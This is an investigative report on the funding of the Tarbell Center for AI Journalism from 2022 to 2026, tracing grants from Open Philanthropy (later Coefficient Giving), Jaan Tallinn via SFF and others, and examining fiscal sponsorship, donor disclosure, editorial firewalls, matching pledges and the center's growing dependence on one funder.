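# Who funds the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism

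## How the Tarbell Fellowship began and who paid for it, 2022 to 2024

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that pays and trains reporters to cover artificial intelligence. It began in 2022 as a single fellowship, named after Ida Tarbell, the American journalist who investigated Standard Oil. By 2025 it was running four programmes, which it described on its Manifund fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. The fellowship lasts 12 months and gives early-career journalists training in AI, a stipend of up to $70,000 and nine months in a newsroom such as Bloomberg, The Guardian or TIME. Tarbell Grants give freelancers, staff reporters and small newsroom teams $1,000 to $15,000 for original reporting on AI. Residencies give senior writers time for longer work. The fourth programme, Transformer, is an AI news publication that Tarbell owns and runs.

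### The main funders and their reasons

Four funders gave most of the money shown in public records up to 2024. The largest is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker founded to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles donors and nonprofits, attributes nearly all of Open Philanthropy's funding to the couple. Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its interests include global catastrophic risks, and it counts advanced AI among the possible causes.

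The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which outside assessors recommend gifts and a wealthy donor funds them. Tarbell's donor was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who co-founded Skype. SFF staff say it focuses on organisations concerned with the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. The assessors use Tallinn's priorities as a guide but may recommend gifts outside them.

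The EA Infrastructure Fund is part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing good that have the largest effect. It leaves direct work on particular causes to its sister funds. Its managers look for projects that bring talent, capital and knowledge to that work, as EA Funds' *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* explains, and a program meant to move people into influential careers fits that description well. The Future of Life Institute, which gave Tarbell the least of the four, is a nonprofit that campaigns for controls on dangerous technology, especially AI.

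These four funders have ties to one another. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund until 2023, worked at Open Philanthropy, according to the fund's grant report, *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023). In 2023, Open Philanthropy also began giving the fund two dollars for every dollar from other donors.

### From a careers charity to a journalism fellowship

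Cillian Crosson founded the fellowship and still runs the center. In 2021, before starting the fellowship, he set up Training for Good with Steve Thompson and Jan-Willem van Putten through the yearly programme of Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new nonprofits. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good* reports that their seed grant was $175,000.

Training for Good spent its first year trying out about seven programmes, including courses in salary negotiation and grantmaking. It kept only the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which had placed seven people in European think tanks. The founders wanted to know whether the same model would work in other influential careers that were hard to enter, and they picked journalism. In a plan published in November 2022, Training for Good told fellow effective altruists that it aimed to get people into careers their community had neglected, and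 that journalists could encourage good policies and hold powerful people to account.

Crosson had already invited applications on 2 September 2022, in a post signed Cillian_, *Applications for the 2023 Tarbell Fellowship now open (one-year journalism programme)*. The advertised subjects were global poverty and existential risks, and the November plan added animal welfare. More than 950 people applied. Training for Good had expected to take up to ten and took five. Three went to TIME, one went to Coda, and the fifth received support to freelance with the New Yorker, according to an application for 2024 funding that Tarbell posted on Manifund, an online funding platform. In the application, Crosson described what four of the five would do next. Only one was going to cover risks from AI. The other three were working on global development, on nuclear policy and national security, and on violence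 between intimate partners, so some of the earliest money for the fellowship paid for reporting on subjects other than AI.

A year later, in Cillian_'s *Tarbell Fellowship 2024* (28 September 2023), Crosson limited the fellowship to people who wanted to cover artificial intelligence and made the nine-month newsroom placement a standard part of the programme. Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the fellowship that month. The public record doesn't show who proposed the focus on AI. The funder may have prompted it, but Crosson's background in AI policy training would explain it just as well.

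On its page, the incubator Charity Entrepreneurship said the founders expected fellows to "positively shape the public discourse on AI & encourage the adoption of effective regulation". This was a policy goal stated to donors when the fellowship was one project of a careers charity, but it isn't evidence that anyone told a fellow what to write.

### How a gift reached a fellow

In 2024 the fellowship had no charity status of its own in the United States. It used a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without such status. The sponsor was Players Philanthropy Fund, a Maryland charitable trust. US tax authorities recognise the trust as a 501(c)(3) public charity, so gifts to it are tax-deductible. The fellowship gave its legal identity as "Players Philanthropy Fund DBA Training for Good" (DBA means "doing business as") on *Tarbell*, a donation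 page on the platform Every.org. On paper, an American donor to Tarbell was giving to the Maryland trust, which used Training for Good as a trading name, and Tarbell was a programme under that name.

Tallinn's 2024 gift came through a funding round that Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes. The round had twelve assessors, with six on the Main Track and three each on specialised tracks for fairness and freedom, plus a simulated assessor whose opinions were the average of everyone's. Assessors drew up a marginal utility function for each applicant, estimating how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn drew up similar functions for the assessors, setting how far he would defer to each of them. Software combined the two into recommended sums, which Tallinn could then adjust.

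The gift to the Tarbell Fellowship was $520,000, of which $507,000 came from the Main Track. The fairness assessors recommended $4,000 and the freedom assessors $3,000. Almost all of the gift therefore depended on the judgement of six people, three of whom let SFF publish their names: the blogger Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan. The legal recipient was Players Philanthropy Fund. Training for Good's staff could use the money for the fellowship's costs, including stipends for fellows working in other companies' newsrooms.

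Fiscal sponsorship is common and lawful, but it makes the money harder to follow. A fiscal sponsor's annual return, Form 990, covers its sponsored projects together. In the same SFF round, Tallinn was also due to give Players Philanthropy Fund a total of $357,000 for three unrelated projects, so a reader could not pick out Tarbell's share from the sponsor's total income alone. Tarbell has since become a charity in its own right, with its own tax number, according to its later Every.org page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

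### The grants, from October 2022 to the end of 2024

The first large sum is $593,334 from the EA Infrastructure Fund. Trace's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants that Manifund runs, counts all of it as money for Tarbell, but the grant's stated purpose was much wider. Longterm Wiki's *12-month budget*, a page on an unofficial reference site, lists it as an October 2022 grant to Training for Good for a year's budget, covering salaries for the equivalent of 4.5 full-time staff and stipends for trainees entering "AI governance, journalism, etc". That phrase puts policy before journalism, and the charity's EU fellowship was older and better tested than its journalism fellowship. Training for Good expected to pay journalism fellows between $35,000 and $50,000 each, or $175,000 to $250,000 for five people, with the Oxford summit and staff time as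 additional costs. Nobody has published how the grant was divided between the two fellowships, but crediting Tarbell with the full amount almost certainly overstates its share.

The $593,334 grant to Training for Good was unusually large for this fund. Barnes and Zhang count 264 recommended applications in 2022, totaling $11,265,585, or about $43,000 each, so Training for Good received nearly 14 times the average. They explain a separate $114,411 grant to the EU fellowship, praising its record of getting graduates into policy jobs, but they don't explain the larger grant because they chose their examples from 2023.

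The year of the EA Infrastructure Fund's support is somewhat uncertain. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a directory entry that lists donors, dates it to 2023, perhaps because the first fellows started that year.

The next grant came from Open Philanthropy in September 2023. Open Philanthropy originally announced $575,000 to Training for Good. *Training for Good*, a page by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, now lists $999,000 and notes that the amount was "updated in February 2025". In both versions, the grant was to support the Tarbell Fellowship, pay general operating costs at Training for Good and let one current fellow stay longer.

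The extra $424,000 is most likely a top-up recorded under the original award date, but Good Ventures doesn't say so, and a corrected mistake would look the same. If it was a top-up, some of the money listed under September 2023 was committed later, possibly as late as 2025, and a year-by-year chart of Tarbell's income will show it too early.

This grant is also hard to attribute, though less so than the first. Its title names the fellowship, but the general operating support also helped an organisation that had an annual budget above $1 million and a second fellowship to run. Neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures states what portion was for Tarbell. The grant did not meet all of the fellowship's needs. In its application for 2024, Tarbell reported a funding gap of $405,000, about three quarters of which was for operations and the unfunded part of that year's fellowship budget.

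Open Philanthropy filed the 2023 grant under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Foundations that support the press usually describe their grants in terms of local news or accountability. Open Philanthropy's category is better evidence of its motive than the neutral description of the programme beneath it, and it explains why the funder wanted more journalists with this expertise. It doesn't establish that the fellows shared the funder's views, or had to.

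Open Philanthropy's first grant for the Tarbell Fellowship seems to be the one from September 2023. Trace counts five grants from Open Philanthropy in all, so an earlier one is possible, but the only candidate among the other grants to Training for Good on Longterm Wiki is $69,000 from July 2022, which was for the EU fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave a further $816,000 in November 2024, so the remaining three grants in Trace's count would date from 2025 or later.

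Tallinn's $520,000 gift dates from the second half of 2024. The announcement and the fuller table of past recommendations on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) website both give that amount, which also equals Trace's total for Tallinn minus his two later gifts. The stated purpose was "general support of Tarbell Fellowship", which places very few restrictions on how the money could be used. Tarbell had probably received $10,000 of it in advance as what SFF calls a speculation grant.

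The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000 for a narrower purpose, the Tarbell Grants, which pay established journalists for individual stories. The institute's *Tarbell* (2025) is dated 1 February 2025, while Civic Tech Field Guide dates the gift to 2024; a decision late in 2024 and an announcement early in 2025 would explain the difference. The institute names the recipient only as Tarbell, without specifying a legal entity. Eligible subjects include harms from AI, the inner workings of leading AI companies and lobbying over AI policy. The institute itself campaigns on AI policy, but the wording of the list very closely follows Tarbell's own appeal on Every.org, so it probably reflects what Tarbell proposed more than what the institute asked for.

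Civic Tech Field Guide lists several smaller donors without saying how much they gave. It lists the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation for both 2023 and 2024. For 2024 alone, it adds Hazel Browne, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and ACX Grants, a programme run by Scott Alexander, who also assessed applications for SFF. On Every.org, two supporters, Aaron Gertler and Jill Levin, had given towards a total of $7,530 for reporting grants.

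### What a grant database leaves out

An entry in these databases typically lists a funder, a recipient, a date, an amount and a line about purpose. The amount is often a recommendation. SFF warns that some gifts on its 2024 list might never happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or slow to complete, and the Future of Life Institute labels its $150,000 "amount recommended". Neither entry gives a payment date.

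The short entries for Tarbell's early grants also omit their duration and instalments, though funders are free to publish more. The Ford Foundation, for example, breaks down a $390,000 grant to the Midwest Academy, a training institute for activists, into $300,000 approved in May 2021 and increases of $40,000 in March 2022 and $50,000 in February 2023, with start and end dates for the whole grant. A similar breakdown would resolve the $424,000 puzzle. The Tarbell entries also reproduce no grant agreement, so an outsider cannot check whether a funder asked for progress reports, set targets or made later payments depend on results.

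Collections such as Trace have these limits too, and some of their own. Trace's staff aimed to cover as much AI safety funding as they could, and when they announced it, Trace held more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. It includes estimates, marked as such, for some funders that don't report their giving, and AI does most of the sorting by cause. A precise dollar total for one recipient can therefore depend on uncertain decisions about what to count, as with the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant.

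Some grants are never listed publicly. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a sister of the EA Infrastructure Fund, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked that their grants not be reported publicly. According to Charity Entrepreneurship, Training for Good had raised $1,540,000 by January 2023. Even if the seed grant, the $593,334 and the two smaller grants for the EU fellowship all came before that date, they total about $950,000, which leaves nearly $600,000 without a named donor. How much of that helped start the Tarbell Fellowship is unknown. In its own fundraising on Every.org, Tarbell refused anonymous donations above $10,000.

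## A charity of its own: board, budget and disclosure rules in 2025

Tarbell left its fiscal sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund, sometime between late 2024 and the autumn of 2025. The sponsor had received Tallinn's 2024 gift on the fellowship's behalf. For the 2025 round, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Inc. as the receiving charity, while three other projects still received money through Players Philanthropy Fund. The new corporation is a 501(c)(3) public charity with the tax number 33-3721895, according to its Every.org fundraising page.

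The change moved legal control of the money from the fiscal sponsor to Tarbell, though fellows would hardly have noticed. A fiscal sponsor is responsible for the money it receives, and its trustees make the final decision on how a project spends it. Tarbell's own directors now have that responsibility, and they can replace the executive director or turn down a gift. Tarbell must also file its own Form 990.

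### Officers and directors

Trace lists Crosson as president and Sawyer Bernath as treasurer. Both are also on the staff, Crosson as executive director and Bernath as operations director, so neither is independent of the people the board is supposed to oversee. When Tarbell Center for AI Journalism (2025) introduced its team to donors on Manifund, it described four managers and no outside directors. Donors therefore can't tell from this fundraising material how many directors are independent, or whether any of them works for a funder.

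Bernath used to run the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports academics, and sat on the boards of FAR AI, an AI safety research group, and SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics. Both received money from Tallinn in the same 2025 round as Tarbell, with $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, and $754,000 due to SecureBio itself plus $1.5 million for a related project. Tarbell's treasurer therefore had ties to Tallinn's giving beyond Tarbell. Such overlaps are common in a small field with few large donors, and they don't show that anyone acted improperly.

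The other two managers came from journalism. Leah Harrison, the partnerships director, spent more than two decades at Bloomberg, and Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, had been a news editor at The Economist.

### No tax return yet

Searches for the charity's name and tax number turn up no Form 990, so this report has no filed figures for its revenue, spending or pay. A return may still exist. Trace lists Tarbell's officers and could have taken their names from one, since Form 990 filings are among its sources.

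US charities must file their annual tax returns by the fifteenth day of the fifth month after their financial year ends, and can get a six-month extension on request. If Tarbell uses the calendar year, its 2025 return was due in mid-May 2026, or mid-November with the extension. The IRS often takes months to publish a return, but a charity must give a copy to anyone who requests it.

ProPublica's entry *American Journalism Project Inc* gives an idea of the figures to expect in Tarbell's tax return. It shows that the project, which also funds journalism, had revenue of $24.4 million, expenses of $20.4 million and assets of $57.3 million in 2023. Tarbell's return would also give the pay of its top staff and the number of voting directors who count as independent. A director employed by one of Tarbell's funders could still qualify as independent, because the tax definition mostly concerns payments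 and business dealings between a director and the charity.

### What Tarbell discloses about its donors

The return is unlikely to name donors, because public charities may leave names off the public copy. Readers therefore depend on what Tarbell chooses to publish, which includes a list of funders and ranges for at least some of their gifts. According to the conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, Tarbell identified Open Philanthropy as its largest donor and listed the Future of Life Institute and SFF as each giving between $100,000 and $1 million.

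The top of that band is ten times the bottom, so the list puts the Future of Life Institute, whose recommended gift was $150,000, in the same band as Tallinn, who gave $520,000 in 2024 alone. A donor could also increase its giving from $100,000 to $900,000 without changing bands. It isn't clear what period the band covers. Tallinn's 2024 gift and the unconditional part of his 2025 gift total $1,103,000, which is above the limit, so Tarbell was either counting by year or had not yet added the newer money.

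Readers who see only SFF's name also won't learn that the money was Tallinn's. On Every.org, Tarbell credited the $200,000 match to "our generous matching donor" on the same page where it refused anonymous donations above $10,000. Tarbell named SFF in its Manifund appeal, but people who saw only the Every.org appeal wouldn't have known who was behind the offer. The rule doesn't make clear whether it is Tarbell or the public that must know who a large donor is.

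Donor disclosure practices vary among other journalism nonprofits. The Texas Tribune publishes the exact total each donor has given since 2009, beginning with $7,893,741 from Arnold Ventures and the Arnold family. ProPublica discloses gifts of $5,000 or more on the public copy of its Form 990, which the tax rules don't require. Proof News names everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year. Investigative Post's *Financial Transparency Policy* sets the threshold at $500 and bans anonymous donations. Poynter, which trains journalists as Tarbell does, considers only contributions of $50,000 or more significant enough to reveal.

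Tarbell is reasonably open about who funds it compared with these other organizations. Civic Tech Field Guide lists eleven Tarbell funders, including private individuals. Tarbell is less open about amounts, and it could keep the donor of an $8,000 gift anonymous, while ProPublica or Proof News would have to disclose it. Most of the exact figures for Tarbell come from its funders' grant pages, so they don't cover donors who don't publish their grants.

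### The wording of the firewall

Tarbell has separate editorial firewalls for its fellows and for Transformer. The Washington Examiner reports that, under the rule for fellows, neither Tarbell nor its donors control what the fellows produce. Tarbell says it selects applicants for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Crosson told the newspaper that fellows and their host newsrooms have "complete autonomy from Tarbell".

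Transformer needs a different rule because Tarbell is its publisher. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) names Coefficient Giving as Transformer's main funder and says that funders have no part in choosing stories and "do not review or influence the content, conclusions, or framing" of its reporting. Transformer promises to disclose the relationship whenever it reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. It also claims editorial independence from Tarbell, although Tarbell presents Transformer's editor to donors as one of its managers.

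The same policy bars Transformer's staff from owning AI-related funds or shares in individual companies they cover. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about possible conflicts. These limits do not apply to funders' investments.

Like most firewalls, Tarbell's lets donors choose a subject. Proof News, for example, may take donations for coverage of particular topics, but says it will "cede no right of review or influence of editorial content". The Future of Life Institute's gift to Tarbell was likewise for a particular subject, funding grants for AI reporting. Tarbell decides which proposals receive those grants, so it can affect which stories are produced even if it leaves the reporter alone afterwards.

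Some newsrooms also restrict contact with donors. Huseman of Votebeat, a nonprofit that covers US elections, told Columbia Journalism Review that Votebeat's reporters don't speak to funders or appear at funding events. Transformer's funders are active in the field it covers, so it could hardly avoid them entirely and relies on disclosure instead. In the same article, Sharene Azmi of the Institute for Nonprofit News, which vets its member newsrooms for independence and transparency, called the worry about donors overblown and pointed out that people used to worry about advertisers in the same way. The comparison works better for a newsroom with many small advertisers than for one with a single main funder.

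### Who gave in 2025

Open Philanthropy gave $2,888,000 in August 2025, more than its 2023 and 2024 grants combined. Tallinn's recommended gift was $783,000, with $583,000 carrying no fundraising condition and $200,000 as a matching pledge. Tarbell had already received $20,000 of the $583,000 as a speculation grant, so $563,000 of it was still to come.

In 2024, nearly all of the money recommended for Tarbell in SFF's process came from the six Main Track assessors. In 2025, they accounted for $286,000, the fairness assessors for $48,000 and the freedom assessors for $47,000. The largest part, $402,000, came from the simulated average assessor, and only FAR AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI received more from it. This suggests that many of the twelve assessors thought fairly well of Tarbell, although SFF's system generally favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about.

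Civic Tech Field Guide also lists three donors for 2025, without amounts: the Casey & Family Foundation, the Newman Family Charitable Fund and Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommended $10,000 from a budget that Manifund had given him to distribute. He wrote on Tarbell's Manifund page that several of its journalists had interviewed him, and that their questions were better prepared and often more critical than those of their senior colleagues. He was in a good position to judge their work, but his recommendation also meant that one of the journalists' sources was helping to fund them.

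### How the match worked

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) introduced matching pledges in 2025. Its *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose whether to request one and propose the matching rate (from 25 cents to $4 for each outside dollar), fundraising target and deadline. Under Tarbell's terms, SFF would match donations dollar for dollar, up to $200,000, if they arrived by 30 June 2026.

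After each quarter, Tarbell could send SFF its donation receipts and claim the matching money. SFF pays nothing for a quarter in which the match comes to less than $10,000. If outsiders gave Tarbell $60,000 in one quarter, Tallinn would add $60,000, leaving $140,000 of the pledge. If they gave $150,000 in the next, Tallinn would add only the remaining $140,000. Tarbell could keep what it had already claimed even if it didn't reach the full target.

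Asking for a match can also increase the size of the recommended gift. SFF's software first works out what each applicant would get without matching. It then divides the value of that money plus the expected outside donations by the value of the money alone, and multiplies the assessors' ratings by that ratio. For example, an applicant might be due to receive $600,000, of which $200,000 is a one-to-one pledge that it is sure to claim in full. If every dollar is equally useful, the ratio is $800,000 to $600,000, so the applicant's ratings rise by a third before the software divides the money again. Requesting the match may therefore have added to Tarbell's $583,000, but SFF doesn't publish the figures needed to check.

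The rules on which donations qualified for the match were loose. Donations from Tallinn or an entity he funds did not count, but those from large foundations did, and so did gifts promised before the pledge and paid afterwards. Donors didn't need to know about the match. Open Philanthropy's August grant could have used up the whole $200,000 if the money arrived after SFF told Tarbell about the pledge. In that case, small donors who gave because of the match would have added nothing to what Tallinn paid.

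Applicants could prevent this by asking SFF to exclude a particular donor. It isn't publicly known whether Tarbell did so. But in mid-September 2025, Tarbell was still advertising the full $200,000 and promising to update the amount remaining, which suggests the August grant hadn't triggered the match.

The public appeals raised much less than the target. The Every.org fundraiser had reached $42,428 of a $400,000 goal, which was probably meant to include the match. Donors gave $28,650 through Manifund, but Tarbell returned that money in September 2026. The two figures total $71,078, a little over a third of what Tarbell needed to claim the whole pledge, and the share is lower if they overlap or include matching money. Larger donors may have given the rest directly.

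Marcus Abramovitch, one of the Manifund donors, wrote that he was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from funders other than Open Philanthropy. He also disliked matching campaigns, and called both a sort of tragedy of the commons that effective altruists should resist.

Abramovitch didn't spell out the argument, but it is probably that if Open Philanthropy is willing to cover Tarbell's costs, a dollar from someone else mainly saves Open Philanthropy a dollar, while a charity that Open Philanthropy won't support loses out. Matching has a similar problem. It helps the charity that offers it, but if every charity does the same, donors may choose the best offer rather than the best use of their money.

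Nobody replied to these objections on the page, although Abramovitch had spoken to Crosson for about an hour and a half. SFF says it offers matching because it wants the organisations it supports to have more donors and be more independent, which partly answers the objections. Independence matters more for Tarbell than for most of the charities in the round, because readers have to trust that its journalists can write freely about its funders. More donors would therefore help Tarbell even if Open Philanthropy were willing to fund it entirely. But Tarbell could have looked for more donors without matching, so this doesn't answer the complaint about matching itself.

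### The budget and the appeal for $6.4 million

Tarbell's 2025 budget was $4 million. Open Philanthropy's August grant equaled 72% of that, although a grant made so late in the year was probably meant to pay for some of 2026 as well. On Manifund, Tarbell asked for "an additional $6.4m" to expand.

| Programme | Position in 2025 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 16 fellows a year | 20 in 2026, including 5 with more than five years' experience |
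| Tarbell Grants | $400,000 a year | $800,000 in 2026 |
| Grants to newsrooms and new outlets | None | $500,000 pilot in 2026 |
| Residencies | 3 writers supported so far | 8 a year by 2027, for 6 to 12 months each |
| Transformer | More than 6,000 subscribers | More than 40,000, with a staff of five |

Only some of these plans have a known cost. Doubling the reporting grants would cost $400,000, the newsroom pilot $500,000, and four more fellows at the top stipend of $70,000 another $280,000. These add up to $1.18 million, less than a fifth of the appeal. Residencies and Transformer's staff would account for some of the rest, but probably not all of it, so the $6.4 million may well have included the cost of keeping existing programmes going. If it was all for expansion, Tarbell was planning to spend about $10.4 million a year, more than two and a half times its 2025 budget. The 2025 figures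 are themselves approximate, since elsewhere in the same appeal Tarbell put that year's reporting grants at $350,000, not the $400,000 implied above.

On its older Every.org page, from its time under the fiscal sponsor, Tarbell hoped to support 1,000 high-quality stories by 2029 and to become ten times larger within five years. By 2025 its target was 10,000 stories by 2030. Abramovitch also worried that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely fast and hadn't been very cost-effective so far, though he admitted he had not done many calculations, and he still donated.

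SFF's assessors also thought Tarbell could use more money, but on a much smaller scale. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) simulates how the round would have distributed extra money. Tarbell would have received $150,000 more if there had been an extra $5 million to share among all the applicants, and $380,000 more if there had been an extra $15 million. The larger amount is about 6% of the $6.4 million Tarbell was seeking. Dozens of other organisations were competing for the same money, so the simulation didn't estimate how much Tarbell could spend well, but it does suggest that donors like Tallinn were unlikely to supply most of what it sought.

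## The growth of 2026 and how much comes from one funder

Coefficient Giving supplied most of the money for Tarbell's expansion. By November 2026, Trace had recorded $25,993,457 in gifts to Tarbell since 2022, including five grants from Coefficient Giving worth $23,100,930. The three grants from 2023, 2024 and August 2025 total $4,703,000, so the other two must total $18,397,930, almost four times as much.

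This calculation uses $999,000 for the 2023 grant, the updated amount that Longterm Wiki lists. If Trace still lists the $575,000 that Open Philanthropy originally announced, the two large grants total $18,821,930. The lower total, based on $999,000, is more likely because the 2023 figure changed in February 2025 and Trace's count is much more recent.

### Two grants worth about $18 million

Trace's totals combine the two grants, so it isn't clear how the money was split between them. It's also unclear what Coefficient Giving intended the money for, how many years it covers and whether later payments depend on results.

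At least one of the two large grants probably dates from 2026. Trace charts Tarbell's funding by year on a scale that ends at $20 million. In 2025, Tarbell already had the $2,888,000 grant from August and Tallinn's $783,000. Adding both large grants would bring that year's total to about $22 million, which is more than the chart can show.

The two grants total more than four times Tarbell's 2025 budget and nearly three times the $6.4 million it was seeking that autumn. Coefficient Giving probably expects the money to last several years. But it could have kept Tarbell at its old size for much less, so it evidently wanted Tarbell to grow.

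The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less sure about Tarbell. In a November 2025 review that appears on Trace, he rated its need for funds as high and called the center "pretty unique". But he doubted that AI journalism needed more investment, since he already had no trouble finding tech reporting to read.

Tallinn, Tarbell's second-largest donor, gave $807,000 for general support through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in September 2026. This was his largest gift to Tarbell, but only 3% more than the amount SFF recommended in 2025. Over the same period, Tarbell's largest donor multiplied its support.

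### Checking the 89% share

Coefficient Giving accounts for $23,100,930 of the $25,993,457 total, or 88.9%, which Trace rounds to 89%. Tallinn's three gifts total $2,110,000, or 8%. The EA Infrastructure Fund accounts for 2% and the Future of Life Institute for 1%, and seven smaller donors gave the remaining $39,193.

The total still includes $28,650 that Tarbell raised through Manifund and later returned. On 24 September 2026, Tarbell announced that it had given all of it back and would stop raising money there, citing Manifund's decision to hire Caroline Ellison. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm that spent money belonging to customers of the crypto exchange FTX, and pleaded guilty to fraud. Tarbell didn't elaborate, but any association with the FTX fraud would be awkward for an organisation that pays reporters to investigate companies.

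Manifund also runs the Trace database, which was still counting donations that Manifund had received back two months earlier. This was probably an oversight, as the sum is too small to make anyone look much better or worse.

Trace dates all six donations to 18 June 2026, although Marius Hobbhahn recommended his $10,000 in September 2025 and Marcus Abramovitch said in October 2025 that he was donating. That may be when Manifund passed the money on. The date is 12 days before the deadline for Tallinn's matching pledge, so Tarbell may have claimed matching money for donations that it later returned. If it did, it isn't clear whether it repaid Tallinn.

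Missing donors could affect the share more. Trace and Civic Tech Field Guide each list eleven funders, but only the four largest appear on both lists. The seven missing from Trace include the Casey & Family Foundation, the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation and Cullen O'Keefe. Their amounts aren't public, so any estimate of their effect depends on the amounts one assumes.

Other errors make Coefficient Giving's share look too small. Trace credits Tarbell with the EA Infrastructure Fund's entire $593,334 grant to Training for Good, though much of it probably went to other work. It also counts all of Tallinn's $200,000 matching pledge from 2025, which Tarbell may not have claimed in full. The table shows how much each correction would change the share. Every row after the first excludes the returned $28,650.

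| Change to Trace's figures | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Remove the returned Manifund donations | 89.0% |
| Also add $150,000 for each of the seven missing donors | 85.5% |
| Also add $1 million for each of the seven instead | 70.1% |
| Also remove the EA Infrastructure Fund's grant | 91.1% |
| Also remove that grant and Tallinn's matching pledge | 91.8% |

The third row shows the share if every missing donor gave $150,000, as much as the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's four main early funders. The fourth row is an extreme case, because an individual researcher such as O'Keefe is very unlikely to have given $1 million. So 85% to 92% is a reasonable estimate of the share.

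Some of the other donors' money may have come indirectly from Coefficient Giving. The Washington Examiner describes the Future of Life Institute as a recipient of Open Philanthropy's funding. But even if the institute's whole gift to Tarbell came from that funding, Coefficient Giving's share would rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

The two large grants affect Coefficient Giving's share far more. Without them, its share would be 62%, so an error in Trace's figures for these grants could change the result more than any likely mistake about smaller donors. Tarbell has also become more dependent on Coefficient Giving, its main funder, which provided 96% of the $19.2 million from these two grants and Tallinn's 2026 gift.

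### Higher salaries and a fund for newsrooms

Tarbell planned to increase its annual budget from $4 million in 2025 to $14 million by 2027. Some of the increase pays for larger salaries. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page offers fellows $75,000 to $120,000, depending on experience and the cost of living where they work. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, get $115,000 to $135,000. The maximum stipend in 2025 was $70,000.

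Tarbell planned to take 20 fellows in 2026, including five senior ones. Their salaries would cost between $1.7 million and $2.5 million. Sixteen fellows on the top stipend in 2025 would have cost $1.12 million. Tarbell also pays for travel and accommodation at a weeklong summit, and some fellows can stay in their newsroom for another year. The fellows it is now recruiting will work in newsrooms until May 2028, so it is taking on costs beyond 2027.

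The biggest new expense is a programme of institutional grants, which go to newsrooms and other media organisations rather than individual reporters. Tarbell's 2025 appeal proposed a $500,000 pilot. In October 2026, Tarbell pledged $10 million by the end of 2027, as *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) first reported. That amount is a minimum, according to *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026).

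The first two grants total $730,000, more than the whole pilot would have cost. *Machine Gods*, a free, twice-weekly video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, receives $480,000. NPR's Power and Influence team receives $250,000 to cover how AI affects politics, money and power. Roush names *Machine Gods* itself as the grantee and NPR as its partner, so the $480,000 may not pass through NPR, although some reports call *Machine Gods* an NPR show.

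Most of the grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000, although Abu-Fadel (2026) adds in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that selected projects could receive several million dollars. After the first two grants, Tarbell has at least $9.27 million left to give, enough for 18 grants of $500,000. Newsrooms have until 11 December 2026 to apply in the current round. Tarbell chose the first two recipients before that deadline, and it isn't clear how. It had already worked with Newton through his newsletter, Platformer.

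Tarbell's priorities for the grants include accountability reporting on leading AI companies and investigations of lobbying and campaign finance. They also include AI policy in the US, UK and EU, developments in China, and AI's effects on jobs and potential to transform society. Both favourable and critical stories about AI could fit these priorities, but the grants still fund coverage of the subject that Tarbell's main funders care about.

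Abu-Fadel's article, which an AI drafted and editors revised, puts Tarbell's previous giving at about $400,000 over four years. That sum can't include fellows' stipends. It's hard to believe even for reporting grants alone, because Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in 2025 and $800,000 in 2026. Either Tarbell gave out much less than it planned, or the figure covers a shorter period.

The new grants are also difficult to fit into the $14 million budget. If Tarbell paid out the remaining $9.27 million during 2027, it would have about $4.7 million for everything else, including up to $2.5 million in salaries for fellows. Tarbell, which had 12 staff in October 2026, would then have to run Transformer, the residencies and its own office on little more than $2 million. The budget may leave out some of the institutional grants, or Tarbell may promise money in 2027 and pay it later.

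Tarbell hasn't said which donor is paying for the institutional grants, but most of the money almost certainly comes from Coefficient Giving. The other gifts Trace has recorded since 2022, excluding returned donations, total less than $2.9 million. Even if Tarbell had saved all of it, it would still need $7.1 million from Coefficient Giving, from donors missing from Trace or from money it has yet to raise.

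### What one dominant funder means for the newsrooms

The grant terms give recipients control of all editorial decisions. Crosson described two firewalls to Semafor, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell hadn't interfered in editorial decisions when Newton worked with it. Roose has an interest in saying so because he is a recipient of the new money, but he and Newton would also know if Tarbell had interfered.

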